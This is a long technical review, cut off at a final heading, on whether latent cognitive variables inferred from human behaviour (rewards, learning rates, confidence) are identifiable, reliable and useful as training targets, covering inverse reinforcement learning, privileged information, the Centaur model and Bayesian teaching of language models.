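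Their observer also sees only behaviour. A habit and a careful weighing of options could produce identical actions through different brain activity, so brain recordings might tell them apart. Researchers would still have to decide which activity counts as wanting something. They would probably do so by looking at what people do when it occurs, which relies on some of the same assumptions.

### Which uses survive the ambiguity

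Skalse and colleagues study a milder problem, in which the researcher knows exactly how rewards produce behaviour and has unlimited data. They ask which changes to the reward would leave the data the same:

| Unlimited data on | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in each situation | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| How often a noisy chooser takes each action | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among the chance outcomes of an action |
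| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Nothing about events that can happen |
| Error-free comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | At least the overall scale |

If a person comparing two options never makes mistakes, their choices reveal only which option they prefer. If they make more mistakes when the options are close in value, their error rate also reveals how strong the preference is. Researchers can infer that strength only if they know the exact pattern of the errors. Combining several sources of behavioural data helps when their ambiguities differ, but in a fixed environment most sources are ambiguous in similar ways.

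Whether the leftover ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. The data are good enough if every reward that fits them gives the same result in that use. Nearly every data source is good enough for finding the best policy in the same environment, although error-free comparisons can fall short when chance is involved. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an algorithm could perform nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward, without recovering that reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes a similar distinction between imitation, where the inferred preferences only have to help the learner imitate, and understanding what someone wants, where they have to be the right ones.

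A training target can therefore be useful without being unique. If a developer wants a model to flag the photographs that people found hardest, any measure of doubt that ranks the photographs correctly is enough.

Applying an inferred reward to a new environment is much harder. Suppose pressing a button flips a fair coin, and someone presses it exactly as often as a person would who values the outcome at 1 on average. They might value each side at 1, or heads at 100 and tails at −98. If the coin is later weighted to land on tails every time, the button is worth 1 in the first case and −98 in the second. Direct comparisons of heads with tails would distinguish the two cases. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever a new environment responds differently to an action, a reward inferred only from choices of action can take practically any value there. The theorem requires rewards that depend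 on how an action turns out, as many human rewards do. This is a problem for the dark-matter proposal, since one of its main hoped-for benefits is that models trained on latent variables will generalise better to new situations.

### When the account of human error is slightly wrong

Researchers don't know exactly how wants produce actions, so they typically assume that people choose the best option with some random error. But people also make systematic errors, which can lead researchers to badly wrong conclusions about what they want. If errors are assumed to be random, someone who means to get up at six but presses the snooze button every morning appears to want to stay in bed.

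Skalse and Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), worked out how much error of this kind the standard assumptions tolerate. The assumption that people act optimally tolerates none, while the Boltzmann-rational model, in which mistakes are exponentially rarer the more reward they lose, tolerates many kinds. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), found that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. These findings are compatible because the first concerns particular departures from the model that still lead to a reward with the right best actions, while the second concerns how far off the reward can be when behaviour departs only slightly from the model.

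A small departure from the assumed model can distort an estimate. Suppose someone prefers A to B so strongly that they would choose B only once in 10,000 tries. Under the slot-machine choice rule with β set to 1, the difference in worth between A and B is 9.2. If the person also presses the wrong button once in every 100 tries, a researcher whose model doesn't account for slips would estimate the difference at 4.6, half the true value, although only about 1% of the choices changed.

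Better models of human error help. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the person caused large errors in the inferred reward, and a less wrong model caused smaller ones. Other researchers have modelled known human tendencies, such as discounting the near future more steeply than the far future, or being sensitive to risk. It is also possible in principle to learn the pattern of errors from data, but Shah and colleagues ran into serious practical difficulties when they tried. Learning both the errors and the wants from the same behaviour runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

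### What an inferred variable adds to the data it came from

In Mineault and colleagues' scheme, brain activity X produces both ordinary training data Y and other behaviour Z. Suppose a researcher calculates a latent variable L from Y by a fixed formula. Anyone who has Y and the formula can work out L for themselves, so being told L cannot change their estimate of X:

P(X | Y, L) = P(X | Y)

Under the data processing inequality in information theory, no calculation on Y can add to the information Y contains about X. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards, showing that anything computed from a data source retains all of that source's ambiguity about the reward.

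Suppose 100 people label a photograph "truck", and 20 of them are in doubt. Given only the label, the chance that a particular person was in doubt is 20%, and no formula applied to the label can improve on that estimate. Now suppose we also record who hesitates before answering. If 12 of the 20 doubters and 8 of the 80 who are sure hesitate, the chance of doubt is 60% for someone who hesitated and 10% for someone who didn't. Hesitation adds information because doubters hesitate more often than other people who gave the same label. If both groups hesitated equally often, it would add none. Brain recordings can also add information if they differ between doubters and other people who gave the same label.

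Any benefit from L must therefore come from something other than new evidence about the person. One possible source is the cognitive model's assumptions. Mineault and colleagues describe such models as imposing "a strong prior on X", and they count it as an advantage that the method needs no new types of data. This helps if the assumptions are right, because a good cognitive model condenses the findings of many experiments on other people, and training on L can pass these on to a network that may not have learned them from Y alone. Training on L passes on wrong assumptions just as efficiently.

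If researchers run new experiments, fit a cognitive model to the choices and train a network on the inferred variables, any improvement might come from the new choices themselves. Training a second network directly on those choices would show how much the inference added. Training a third on variables from a rival model, such as the habit model that ignores payouts, would help show whether the first model's particular assumptions mattered. If the habit model's variables helped just as much, the improvement would be poor evidence that the first network had learned anything about how people judge worth.

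### Help that is available only in training

The other possible benefit is easier learning, since a variable that is redundant in principle can still save a learner a great deal of work. *A new learning paradigm* (Vapnik and Vashist, 2009) formalised this idea as learning using privileged information. An ordinary learner trains on pairs of an input x and an answer y. Here a teacher adds a third item, x*, which the learner sees only during training. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of a system that must classify biopsy images from their pixels but can also use a pathologist's written reports during training. Confidence ratings, eye movements and brain recordings would all be privileged information for a model that later works without them.

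The theory grew out of the support vector machine, a method that separates two categories with a boundary and leaves as wide a margin on each side as it can. When no boundary separates the examples perfectly, the method also has to estimate a "slack" for each one, which measures how badly that example violates the margin. With N numbers describing the boundary and ℓ examples, it must estimate N + ℓ quantities from only ℓ examples. If a teacher supplied the true slacks, the method would have to estimate only the N numbers, and the bound on the learner's excess error would shrink in proportion to 1/ℓ instead of 1/√ℓ. About 320 examples with the slacks would then give the same guarantee as 100,000 without them.

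No real teacher knows the slacks, but x* may allow a simple formula to estimate them. The learner gains speed only if that formula is itself easy to learn. A labeller's doubt seems a natural candidate for x*, since it marks the photographs that the boundary should not bend to fit. *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012) describes a stranger choice by Vapnik and Vashist, who had a program distinguish handwritten fives from eights in images of 10 by 10 pixels and gave it an expert's poetic descriptions of the digits as privileged information. They converted each description into 21 scores for qualities such as stability, aggressiveness and "two-part-ness".

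Vapnik and Izmailov point out that a rule based on the pathologist's reports cannot beat the best possible rule based on the images, because the pathologist wrote the reports by looking at the images. The reports can only help the learner find a good rule with fewer examples. Privileged information can also come from outside the input. For example, a surgical team may record complications during an operation whose outcome the system must predict beforehand. The system won't have those records when it makes a prediction, so they can only help it learn to make better use of what doctors knew before the operation.

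Later tests suggest that the benefit is fragile. *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) repeated a well-known simulation in which the privileged information was each example's exact distance from the true boundary, before random noise affected the answer. With 200 training examples, this information raised accuracy from 87% to 95%. Without it, accuracy reached 92% with 500 examples and 95% with 2,000. Some gains in other published experiments disappeared when the researchers trained the ordinary model for longer, or were just as large when they replaced the privileged information with a constant. On four real datasets, from fields including online retail and healthcare, they found no benefit. They conclude that neither theory nor experiment gives solid evidence that the extra knowledge passes to the final model.

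*Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (Ding and Akoglu, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Ding and Akoglu trained models to spot outliers in artificial tables of numbers for which they knew every hidden setting. One version of the model also received summary statistics of each table, such as the mean and variance of every column. A second received the true centres and spreads of the clusters that had generated the data, and a third received the true settings behind each individual row. All three learned faster and ended with lower error than a model without the extra information, and the gains grew with the quality of that information. The second and third versions also had the true values at test time, which favours them in the comparison, but a model that learned to reconstruct the cluster centres and spreads from the table performed about as well as one that received them.

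The summary statistics are the most relevant case for inferred variables, because anyone can calculate them from the table. (They also covered the unlabelled test rows, so they may have added a little information.) Ding and Akoglu argue that the statistics save the network work that would otherwise take up some of its layers. In a larger experiment, the researchers could read properties of the data from earlier layers when a model was trained with privileged information than when it was trained without it.

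The two papers point to different conclusions about whether such help lasts. In the simulation that Provodin and colleagues repeated, privileged information stopped helping once there was more data, while Ding and Akoglu's models kept an advantage to the end of training. Mineault and colleagues want to improve abilities for which they think data is scarce, where such help is more likely. But Ding and Akoglu could give their models the true hidden settings because they had chosen them. Nobody can supply the true value of a person's confidence, and a network that learns to reconstruct a bad estimate of it will reproduce the errors.

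## How well fitted cognitive variables hold up when tested on people

Researchers can catch bad estimates of a hidden variable without knowing its true value. They check whether repeated estimates are similar, and whether the estimates relate to other things as the real variable should. Psychologists developed these checks for tests and questionnaires, and have only recently begun to apply them to estimates from cognitive models.

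### What makes a measure valid

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the classic account of such checks in 1955. A construct is a quantity that a theory assumes, such as anxiety, and construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the quantity it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl argued that a theory links each construct to other constructs and to observable events, and that researchers can test these links. For example, scores on an anxiety questionnaire should rise before an exam, correlate with other measures of anxiety, and have little relation to vocabulary.

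Denny Borsboom and colleagues objected in 2004 to defining validity by what scores correlate with. On their realist view, a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary and age much as a reading test does, but it is not a valid measure of reading ability because reading ability does not affect shoe size. *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) concludes from the realist view that validity is a theoretical question. Data can make it more or less plausible that a measure is valid, but cannot prove it.

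A realist reading of the slot-machine model's learning rate, α, holds that something in the player's head sets how far each result moves their estimate of a machine, and that this same thing produced the fitted number. The practical tests can more easily show that this reading is false than that it is true.

### Players whose minds are known

The easiest test to run, parameter recovery, needs no human participants. As Wilson and Collins describe it, a researcher simulates players with known learning rates, fits the model to their choices, and compares the fitted values with the true ones. Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for the slot-machine model. The values agreed fairly well except when β, which sets how consistently a player picks the better machine, was very small or very large.

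Extreme values of β cause trouble. A player with a β of zero chooses at random, so their choices carry no information about how they learn. At the other extreme, if a player's estimates for the two machines differ by 0.5, a player with a β of 20 picks the worse machine about once in 22,000 choices, and one with a β of 40 picks it even less often, so no realistic experiment could tell the two players apart.

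Model recovery applies the same idea to whole models. The researcher simulates data from each of several rival models, fits all of them to every dataset, and counts how often the model that generated the data scores best. Suppose a pure habit model scores best on 90% of the datasets it generated, but also on 30% of those the learning model generated. If one of the two models is right and both were equally plausible beforehand, a habit model that scores best on real data has a 75% chance of being the right explanation. The score also has to penalise flexibility, since a model with one adjustable number per choice would fit any record perfectly and explain nothing. Adding a different kind of evidence, such as what people say while they choose, can change which model scores best.

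Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a "best-case scenario". The simulated players follow the model's equations exactly, which real people presumably don't.

### Measuring the same person twice

If a fitted number describes a lasting trait, it should be similar when the same person is tested again. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, tested this for exploration, the habit of trying options that are not known to be the best. They had 175 people play three slot-machine games and repeat them six weeks later. In one of the games, the horizon task, the experimenter dictates the first four plays, and the player then makes either one or six free choices between two machines. A player with six choices left can benefit from trying the less familiar machine, because there is time to use what they learn.

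Witte and colleagues scored reliability on a scale from 0, where the differences between people did not persist at all, to 1, where they stayed the same. The preference for less familiar options scored 0.51 in two of the games and 0.30 in the horizon task. The influence of expected payouts on choice scored 0.47 in the same two games and 0.11 in the horizon task. If such values follow a bell curve, a reliability of 0.5 means that two people picked at random keep the same order at the second session about two-thirds of the time. At 0.11 they keep it 53% of the time, hardly better than the 50% expected by chance.

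All these parameters had passed the recovery test reasonably well, though those in the horizon task did worst, partly because the game measures exploration as the difference between the long and short conditions, which combines the noise of both. How often a person switched machines, a much cruder measure, was more reliable than any fitted parameter, with a reliability between 0.56 and 0.69. Most of the questionnaires and working-memory tests in the same study scored above 0.75.

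The reliability of fitted learning rates varies widely between studies. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* (2023) reports respectable values of 0.60 for learning from rewards and 0.63 for learning from punishments, in 47 people. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* (2023) reports 0.23 for wins and 0.53 for losses. In *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* (2023), most measures scored between 0.4 and 0.77, but the learning rate for punishment scored −0.45, so people with high values the first time tended to have low ones the second.

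Reliability can be low because people really changed between sessions, particularly through practice, and not just because the measurement was noisy. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (2025), the parameters for sensitivity to reward and punishment almost tripled between the first session and another three days later, then levelled off. Reliability is also low when people barely differ from one another, because their ranking is then unstable. A parameter could therefore be fairly accurate for the average person and still be useless for telling two people apart.

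### The same people in three tasks

A learning rate that belongs to a person should also follow them from one task to another. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, tested 291 people aged 8 to 30 on three learning tasks in one session. In one task, participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, where a correct answer earned a reward 70% of the time and a wrong one 30%. In another, they looked for gold coins in two boxes. Only one box held coins at any moment, and the coins changed boxes without warning. The last task was to learn which of three buttons went with each of up to five pictures, with feedback that was always accurate. For each task, the researchers compared many models and kept the one that did best. The average learning rates were far apart:

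| Task | After a reward | After no reward |
|---|---|---|
| Butterflies and flowers | 0.22 | fixed at 0 |
| Coins that change boxes | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Pictures and buttons | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The same people apparently learned eleven times as fast from a reward in the box task as in the picture task. The gaps between tasks were larger than the differences between people within a task. Much of this is expected. The wrong box never gives a coin, so a single coin shows where the coins currently are, and a sensible player should change their mind at once. The best model for the picture task also has a separate component for working memory, so its learning rate describes only the learning that memory doesn't account for. So the two learning rates probably measure different things, even though they share a name and a symbol.

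After allowing for age, Eckstein and colleagues found a weak tendency for people who learned faster in one task to learn faster in another. Someone whose speed of learning from rewards was one standard deviation above average in the butterfly task was, on average, 0.13 standard deviations above average in the box task and 0.23 above in the picture task. They detected no relationship between the box and picture tasks. The parameter for randomness in people's choices showed the same pattern, with somewhat closer agreement between the butterfly and box tasks.

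To test whether imprecise fitting could explain the weak agreement, the researchers simulated people who each had the same parameters in all three tasks and analysed them in the same way. The analysis detected the agreement in every case, and for most parameters and pairs of tasks, agreement was significantly weaker in the real people than in the simulated ones. One exception was learning from rewards in the butterfly and box tasks, where agreement was not significantly weaker in the real people.

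The choice of task can reverse a conclusion. In the box task, the learning rate after no reward fell to a minimum at around age 13 to 15 and then rose, whereas in the picture task it rose steadily into early adulthood. Using only one of these tasks would have given a misleading account of how teenagers learn from failure.

Witte and colleagues found similarly weak agreement between their three games. The preference for unfamiliar options correlated at 0.39 between two of the games, but at only 0.12 and 0.17 between those games and the third, the horizon task. After simplifying the models, they found two factors common to all the games, but these correlated highly with working memory and not significantly with how exploratory people said they were. In Eckstein and colleagues' data, too, the largest source of variation was how well and how attentively people did the tasks in general. The part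 of a fitted parameter that carries over to new tasks may therefore largely reflect general ability, rather than the specific trait the parameter is named after.

### Centaur: predicting choices without naming the variables

Because fitted variables depend so much on the task, one alternative is to skip them and train only on behaviour, from many tasks at once (outcome-only training). Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, did this with a model called Centaur. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, with about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, and fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from what came before it.

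Centaur predicts people's choices well. On people whose data the researchers had held back, its average score is equivalent to giving 64% probability to each choice a person made, compared with 57% for cognitive models built for the particular experiments and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The comparison slightly disadvantages those models, because psychologists usually fit them to each person separately, but here they were tested on people they hadn't been fitted to. Centaur also improved on Llama in experiments outside its training data, including a planning game with a new cover story, a slot-machine game with three machines instead of two, and a set of logic questions.

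Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that predicting someone's next choice is much easier than behaving like them. Suppose a player chooses machine A for 50 plays, notices that the payouts have reversed, and chooses B for the next 50. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right 98 times out of 99. If it played by itself, it would never switch, because it doesn't use the payouts. Its predictions are accurate because they copy the player's previous choices, which already reflect what the player learned.

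When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play a game of this kind by itself, it adapted only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs it never switched. Plain Llama predicted the choices of simulated learners in this game less accurately than Centaur, but its own switching was more like theirs. In the horizon task, Centaur did not show the human tendency to explore more when more choices remain. It also made far more errors than people on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. Centaur's training data included the horizon task and similar reversal games, but not the card sorting test.

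Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself, with more favourable results. In their simulations of the horizon task, it scored about as well as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and showed a similar preference for unfamiliar options. They compared overall scores and a fitted exploration parameter, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed with the number of plays left, which is what the task was designed to reveal. A model can match the averages but miss that pattern, and the pattern matters more to anyone interested in hidden variables.

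*Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news report for *Science* by O'Grady (2025), describes tests by other critics, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues. Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, where people commonly manage about seven, and gave reaction times of one millisecond when prompted to. Its training dataset, Psych-101, includes memory experiments, but learning to predict people's answers in them evidently did not give Centaur a humanlike memory limit. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) regard the dataset as a valuable resource, but Bowers told *Science* that the model explains nothing about cognition. Binz replied in the same report that researchers could use it to try out experiments before running them on people, or to develop new theories. Centaur would not need to think as people do for either use, though it would need to behave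 as they do for trying out experiments.

### Does Centaur use the right information?

A more specific charge is that models like Centaur mostly continue the pattern of a person's earlier choices. Two papers from 2025, by Xie and Zhu and by Liu and Ding, reported that much of Centaur's accuracy survived when they removed the task instructions or left only the past choices. Each covered four experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, went further. They trained 14 smaller models on the same data and, for eight of them, removed information in stages across 27 experiments. They measured how much of the models' predictive ability remained:

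retention = (chance error − error with information removed) / (chance error − original error)

With two options, the chance error is 0.69, so a model whose error rises from 0.44 to 0.48 retains 0.84 of its advantage over chance. Oh and Gobet found the same average retention when they removed the instructions. When they also replaced the details of what people saw and the feedback they got with vague placeholders such as "some points", retention fell to −0.12, slightly worse than guessing. When they left only the past choices, it was −0.26.

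So these models do rely on what happened in the experiment, which answers the strongest version of the criticism. The result does not show how informative past choices are, because the models had learned from full transcripts and a score below chance suggests that the unfamiliar format misled them. A model trained on past choices alone might do considerably better.

Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion, on new people in familiar experiments. Performance there seems to be limited by the training data or by how consistent people are. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, larger models did clearly better, and only three of the 14 models beat the best model not trained on human choices. Oh and Gobet propose using their models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, so that psychologists know how much their own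 theories have left to explain. They don't regard the models themselves as theories of the mind.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a rule for how people in one experiment chose between two products based on expert ratings. A language model generated the hypothesis that people counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert only to break ties, but this rule predicted choices much less well than Centaur did. The researchers examined the choices that only Centaur predicted correctly and found that people often followed a reliable expert against the majority. They revised the rule to weigh both considerations together, and it then predicted the choices as well as Centaur. Unlike Centaur, the revised rule has an explicit quantity for how much each consideration counts, which psychologists can test in other ways.

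Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *Not Even Wrong*. A theory of memory rules out some results, such as memories becoming easier to retrieve as time passes. Centaur's method would fit such data as readily as real data, so its success is weak evidence about which mechanisms people have. They also note that Centaur reads a text version of each experiment, while many of the human participants saw pictures and worked under time pressure. Nobody has tested people on the text version to check whether it is the same task.

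The evidence from brain data is inconclusive. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted human brain activity better after the model was trained on people's choices. But *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly high agreement with brain activity on a planning task from language models that had no such training. It also reports that these models predicted people's choices comparably well once they could look up information about the task.

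A network trained on data produced by a simple law may still not learn the law. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) cites models trained on simulated orbits, which predicted the paths accurately but failed on related physics tasks. The debate over Centaur hasn't ruled out a similar failure. Centaur may contain something that works like a learning rate or an estimate of worth, but its accuracy is poor evidence either way. To find out, researchers would have to look for the variable inside the network and test whether changing it changes the network's choices.

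### Learning the variables from data

Some researchers let a network find the variables but restrict it so that people can interpret them. A recurrent neural network carries internal numbers from one trial to the next and updates them after each result, much as the slot-machine model updates its estimates. An ordinary recurrent network spreads information over so many numbers that none has a clear meaning. A disentangled recurrent network limits how much information each number can carry, so that only a few useful ones remain after training.

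*Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* applies this method to a complex task whose hidden structure people had to discover. Earlier networks of this type had recovered the expected mechanisms from simple behaviour. Here the network reproduced how 41 people learned the task, including how they applied its general scheme to new versions, and it learned a small set of internal variables that matched the task's structure.

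This is promising, but the researchers first trained the network on artificial data from a handcrafted cognitive model, and only then on data from the 41 people. Some of its variables may therefore come from the handcrafted model and not from the human data. Training several networks from different starting points, some without the artificial data, would help to show which variables are needed to explain the human choices. The variables also need testing against data other than choices, and the researchers propose using brain activity.

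Another approach has a language model write candidate cognitive models as computer code, without training a network on human choices. Oh and Gobet describe one such system, GeCCo, by Rmus and colleagues, whose models matched or beat both Centaur and the best handcrafted models. The variables can be read in the code, but they need the same tests as those in any other model, because even the model that fits best may give the same person a different learning rate from one week to the next.

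### Giving human questionnaires to language models

A developer who trains a model on human confidence could take a shortcut to check whether it now has something similar, by giving it a questionnaire that psychologists have validated on people. Peereboom and colleagues tested whether this works for personality. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people and, about 400 times each, to three OpenAI models that are now well out of date: GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4.

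They then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. People who say they make the first move in social situations also tend to say they make friends quickly, and psychologists attribute both answers to a single trait, extraversion. If the models had the same traits, their answers should fall into the same groups.

On a 60-question test of six broad traits, people's answers grouped roughly as expected, although the standard six-trait structure fitted them only moderately well. Fitting the same structure to answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed, giving impossible values for one model and no solution for the other. On a questionnaire about dark traits such as sadism, the answers of both models had too little in common to suggest any underlying trait. The newer GPT-4 also gave identical answers to some questions every time, which ruled out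 the analysis. Adding up each model's answers would still have produced a psychopathy score, despite the lack of evidence for an underlying trait.

Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their study. Factor analysis needs a population of people who differ, and they treated repeated answers from one model as that population. If a model is more like a single person, its answers differ between runs mainly by chance, and the analysis would find no common trait even if the model had one. The results are therefore better evidence that the scores are uninterpretable than that the traits are absent. Either way, a questionnaire's validity in people does not establish its validity in a model, even one trained on people's answers.

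### What to check before training on a variable

A developer who only wants a more accurate model does not need to worry much about validity, because test scores will show whether the variable helps. Validity matters once someone claims that the model has learned human confidence, or expects the benefit to extend to untested tasks.

Reliability also matters more for some targets than for others. A model meant to imitate particular people needs stable estimates of each person. Averaging over sessions can provide them if the errors in different sessions are independent. Raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 takes four sessions, but starting from the 0.11 that Witte and colleagues found for one parameter, it would take about 34. A target that describes a photograph or a problem is easier, because researchers can average over many people, and that average may be stable even when each person's value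 is not. Averaging does not remove the differences between tasks that Eckstein and colleagues found. Their learning rates of 0.22, 0.77 and 0.07 were already averages over a large group, so testing more people would only have measured the same task-specific numbers more precisely.

With that in mind, a fitted variable should pass roughly these checks before it becomes a target for a general-purpose model:

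- The fitting method recovers it from simulated data, with as many trials per person as the real experiment has and over the range of values that real people show.
- The cognitive model behind it, when it runs by itself, reproduces the pattern that the experiment was designed to reveal, and plausible rivals do not. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn that a model can fit well overall and fail on exactly the comparisons that would tell theories apart.
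- A second round of measurement gives similar values for whatever the training will use, whether that is a person or a photograph.
- It predicts behaviour in a different task, and does so better than working memory or a simple count such as how often people switch.
- It responds to the right interventions. Blurring a photograph should lower the estimate of people's confidence, while moving the answer buttons further apart should leave it alone, even if people then take longer to respond.

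The last check comes closest to Borsboom's requirement that the attribute cause the scores. It needs an experiment, so larger datasets of ordinary behaviour cannot replace it.

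## Training language models on the output of a model of belief

Researchers can avoid some of the difficulty of measuring people by simulating them. Because the researchers write the preferences and rules that determine a simulated person's choices, they know what the correct inference about that person is and can test whether a language model learns to make it. In the closest controlled comparison so far, *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same language models either on the correct answers to a task or on the guesses of an ideal reasoner that had to work the answers out, and the models trained on the guesses learned more.

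### Guessing which flight a customer wants

The language model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated customer. In each of five rounds it sees three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The customer then reveals which flight they wanted but never explains why, so the model has to infer their preferences from their choices.

Each customer has four hidden preferences, one for each feature of a flight, and each preference is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A price preference of −1 means a strong preference for cheap flights, and 1 means a strong preference for expensive ones. The customer multiplies each feature of a flight, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the matching preference, adds up the results, and chooses the flight with the highest total. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible customers, excluding the one who is indifferent to everything.

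The ideal reasoner, called the Bayesian Assistant, is a normative model, meaning that it describes how someone should reason and not how people do. It begins with a prior, a starting belief that all 624 customers are equally likely. After each choice it applies Bayes' rule:

new belief in a preference = old belief × chance of this choice given that preference / overall chance of this choice

The new belief is called the posterior. It becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*).

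Suppose a customer chooses the cheaper of two flights that differ only in price. A customer who doesn't care about price would pick each flight half the time.

| Price preference | Prior | Chance of choosing the cheaper flight | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

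The products add up to 0.5, and dividing each of them by 0.5 gives the posterior. This one choice rules out everyone who likes expensive flights and doubles the probability of each preference for cheap ones. (The paper's own formula is slightly cruder. It treats indifference as fully compatible with either choice, which would give the three surviving preferences a third each.)

The choice doesn't show whether the preference for cheap flights is strong or weak, and no number of similar pairs would. Telling the two apart requires a trade-off. Suppose the customer also has a preference of −0.5 for duration, and one flight is 0.4 cheaper but 0.6 longer than the other. A customer with a price preference of −1 takes the cheaper flight, because it scores 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 more. A customer with a price preference of −0.5 takes the shorter flight, because the cheaper one scores 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 relative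 to it. Some of the hidden numbers are not identifiable even in this artificial world, because 80 of the 624 customers have the same preferences as another customer at half the strength, and so make exactly the same choices even when there are trade-offs.

To make a recommendation, the Bayesian Assistant averages the possible preferences, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the flight that scores highest on that average. In the example the average price preference is −0.6, so it recommends cheap flights. After five rounds it picks the customer's favourite in 81% of new sets of three flights, which is roughly the best anyone could do with so little evidence. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

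Ordinary language models did much worse. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, was right 37% of the time after one round and after five. It did no better when prompted to reason step by step or given 30 rounds. Even when given a description in words of the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs about the customer, it was right only 38% of the time, so it was bad at applying beliefs as well as forming them. When 720 people played the assistant for 48 of the simulated customers, they were right 47% of the time, and some seemed to fall back on simple rules such as always recommending the cheapest flight.

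### Why a good guess can teach more than the right answer

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models (Gemma, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on 6,240 conversations, ten for each customer. In the outcome-only version, an "oracle" that knew the customer's preferences always recommended the flight the customer wanted. In the other version, the Bayesian Assistant made the recommendations and was wrong about 40% of the time.

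After five rounds, Gemma was right 61% of the time when trained on the oracle's answers and 76% of the time when trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses. The gap was similar for Llama (62% and 75%) and Qwen (53% and 68%).

The right answers teach less because they partly depend on facts that the conversation doesn't contain. If the customer who has just chosen the cheaper flight is offered another pair that differs only in price, the posterior above gives a probability of 0.9 (0.4 + 0.4 + half of 0.2) that they will take the cheaper one. The Bayesian Assistant always recommends the cheaper flight. The oracle recommends the expensive flight in one such conversation out of ten, because it has the information that this customer is indifferent and will pick it. A model trained on the oracle's answers therefore sees different recommendations after the same evidence, and has to learn from their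 proportions what the evidence supports. The Bayesian Assistant's answers follow from evidence in the conversation, except in the first round, when it has no evidence and has to guess.

The oracle's answers contain more information about the customer than the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations do. The Assistant calculates its recommendations from the conversation alone, so they add nothing new about the customer, but they are useful because they show how to reason. With unlimited training on the oracle's answers, a model should learn to make much the same recommendations as the Assistant, because Bayes' rule gives the best available predictions of what customers will choose.

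The advantage is therefore probably easier learning, which may not last with longer training. Provodin and colleagues found that some benefits of privileged information disappeared when the ordinary model trained for longer, and Qiu and colleagues trained each model for only one pass through the conversations. They report that adding more conversations brought no significant improvement, so more data alone may not close the gap quickly. But they don't report a long training run on the oracle's answers, which would be the most direct test.

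They did rule out the simpler explanation that wrong answers help by discouraging memorisation. When they replaced 40% of the oracle's answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45%, so the mistakes have to be reasonable ones to help.

Another control is more relevant to cognitive models, which will always be somewhat wrong. The researchers gave the Bayesian Assistant mistaken priors about which preferences are common, and trained Gemma on its recommendations. Gemma reached 71% when the prior was taken from its own skewed expectations, and 66% when the prior was the opposite of those expectations. Even the worse of these teachers produced better results than training on the correct answers. However, only the assistant's priors were wrong, and it still learned from evidence by the correct rule. Qiu and colleagues didn't try a sensible teacher that wasn't Bayesian, such as one that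 recommends whichever flight most resembles the customer's earlier choices. If that had worked equally well, the benefit would come from a teacher whose answers fit the visible evidence, and would depend less on Bayes' rule.

### Hotels, shopping and real customers

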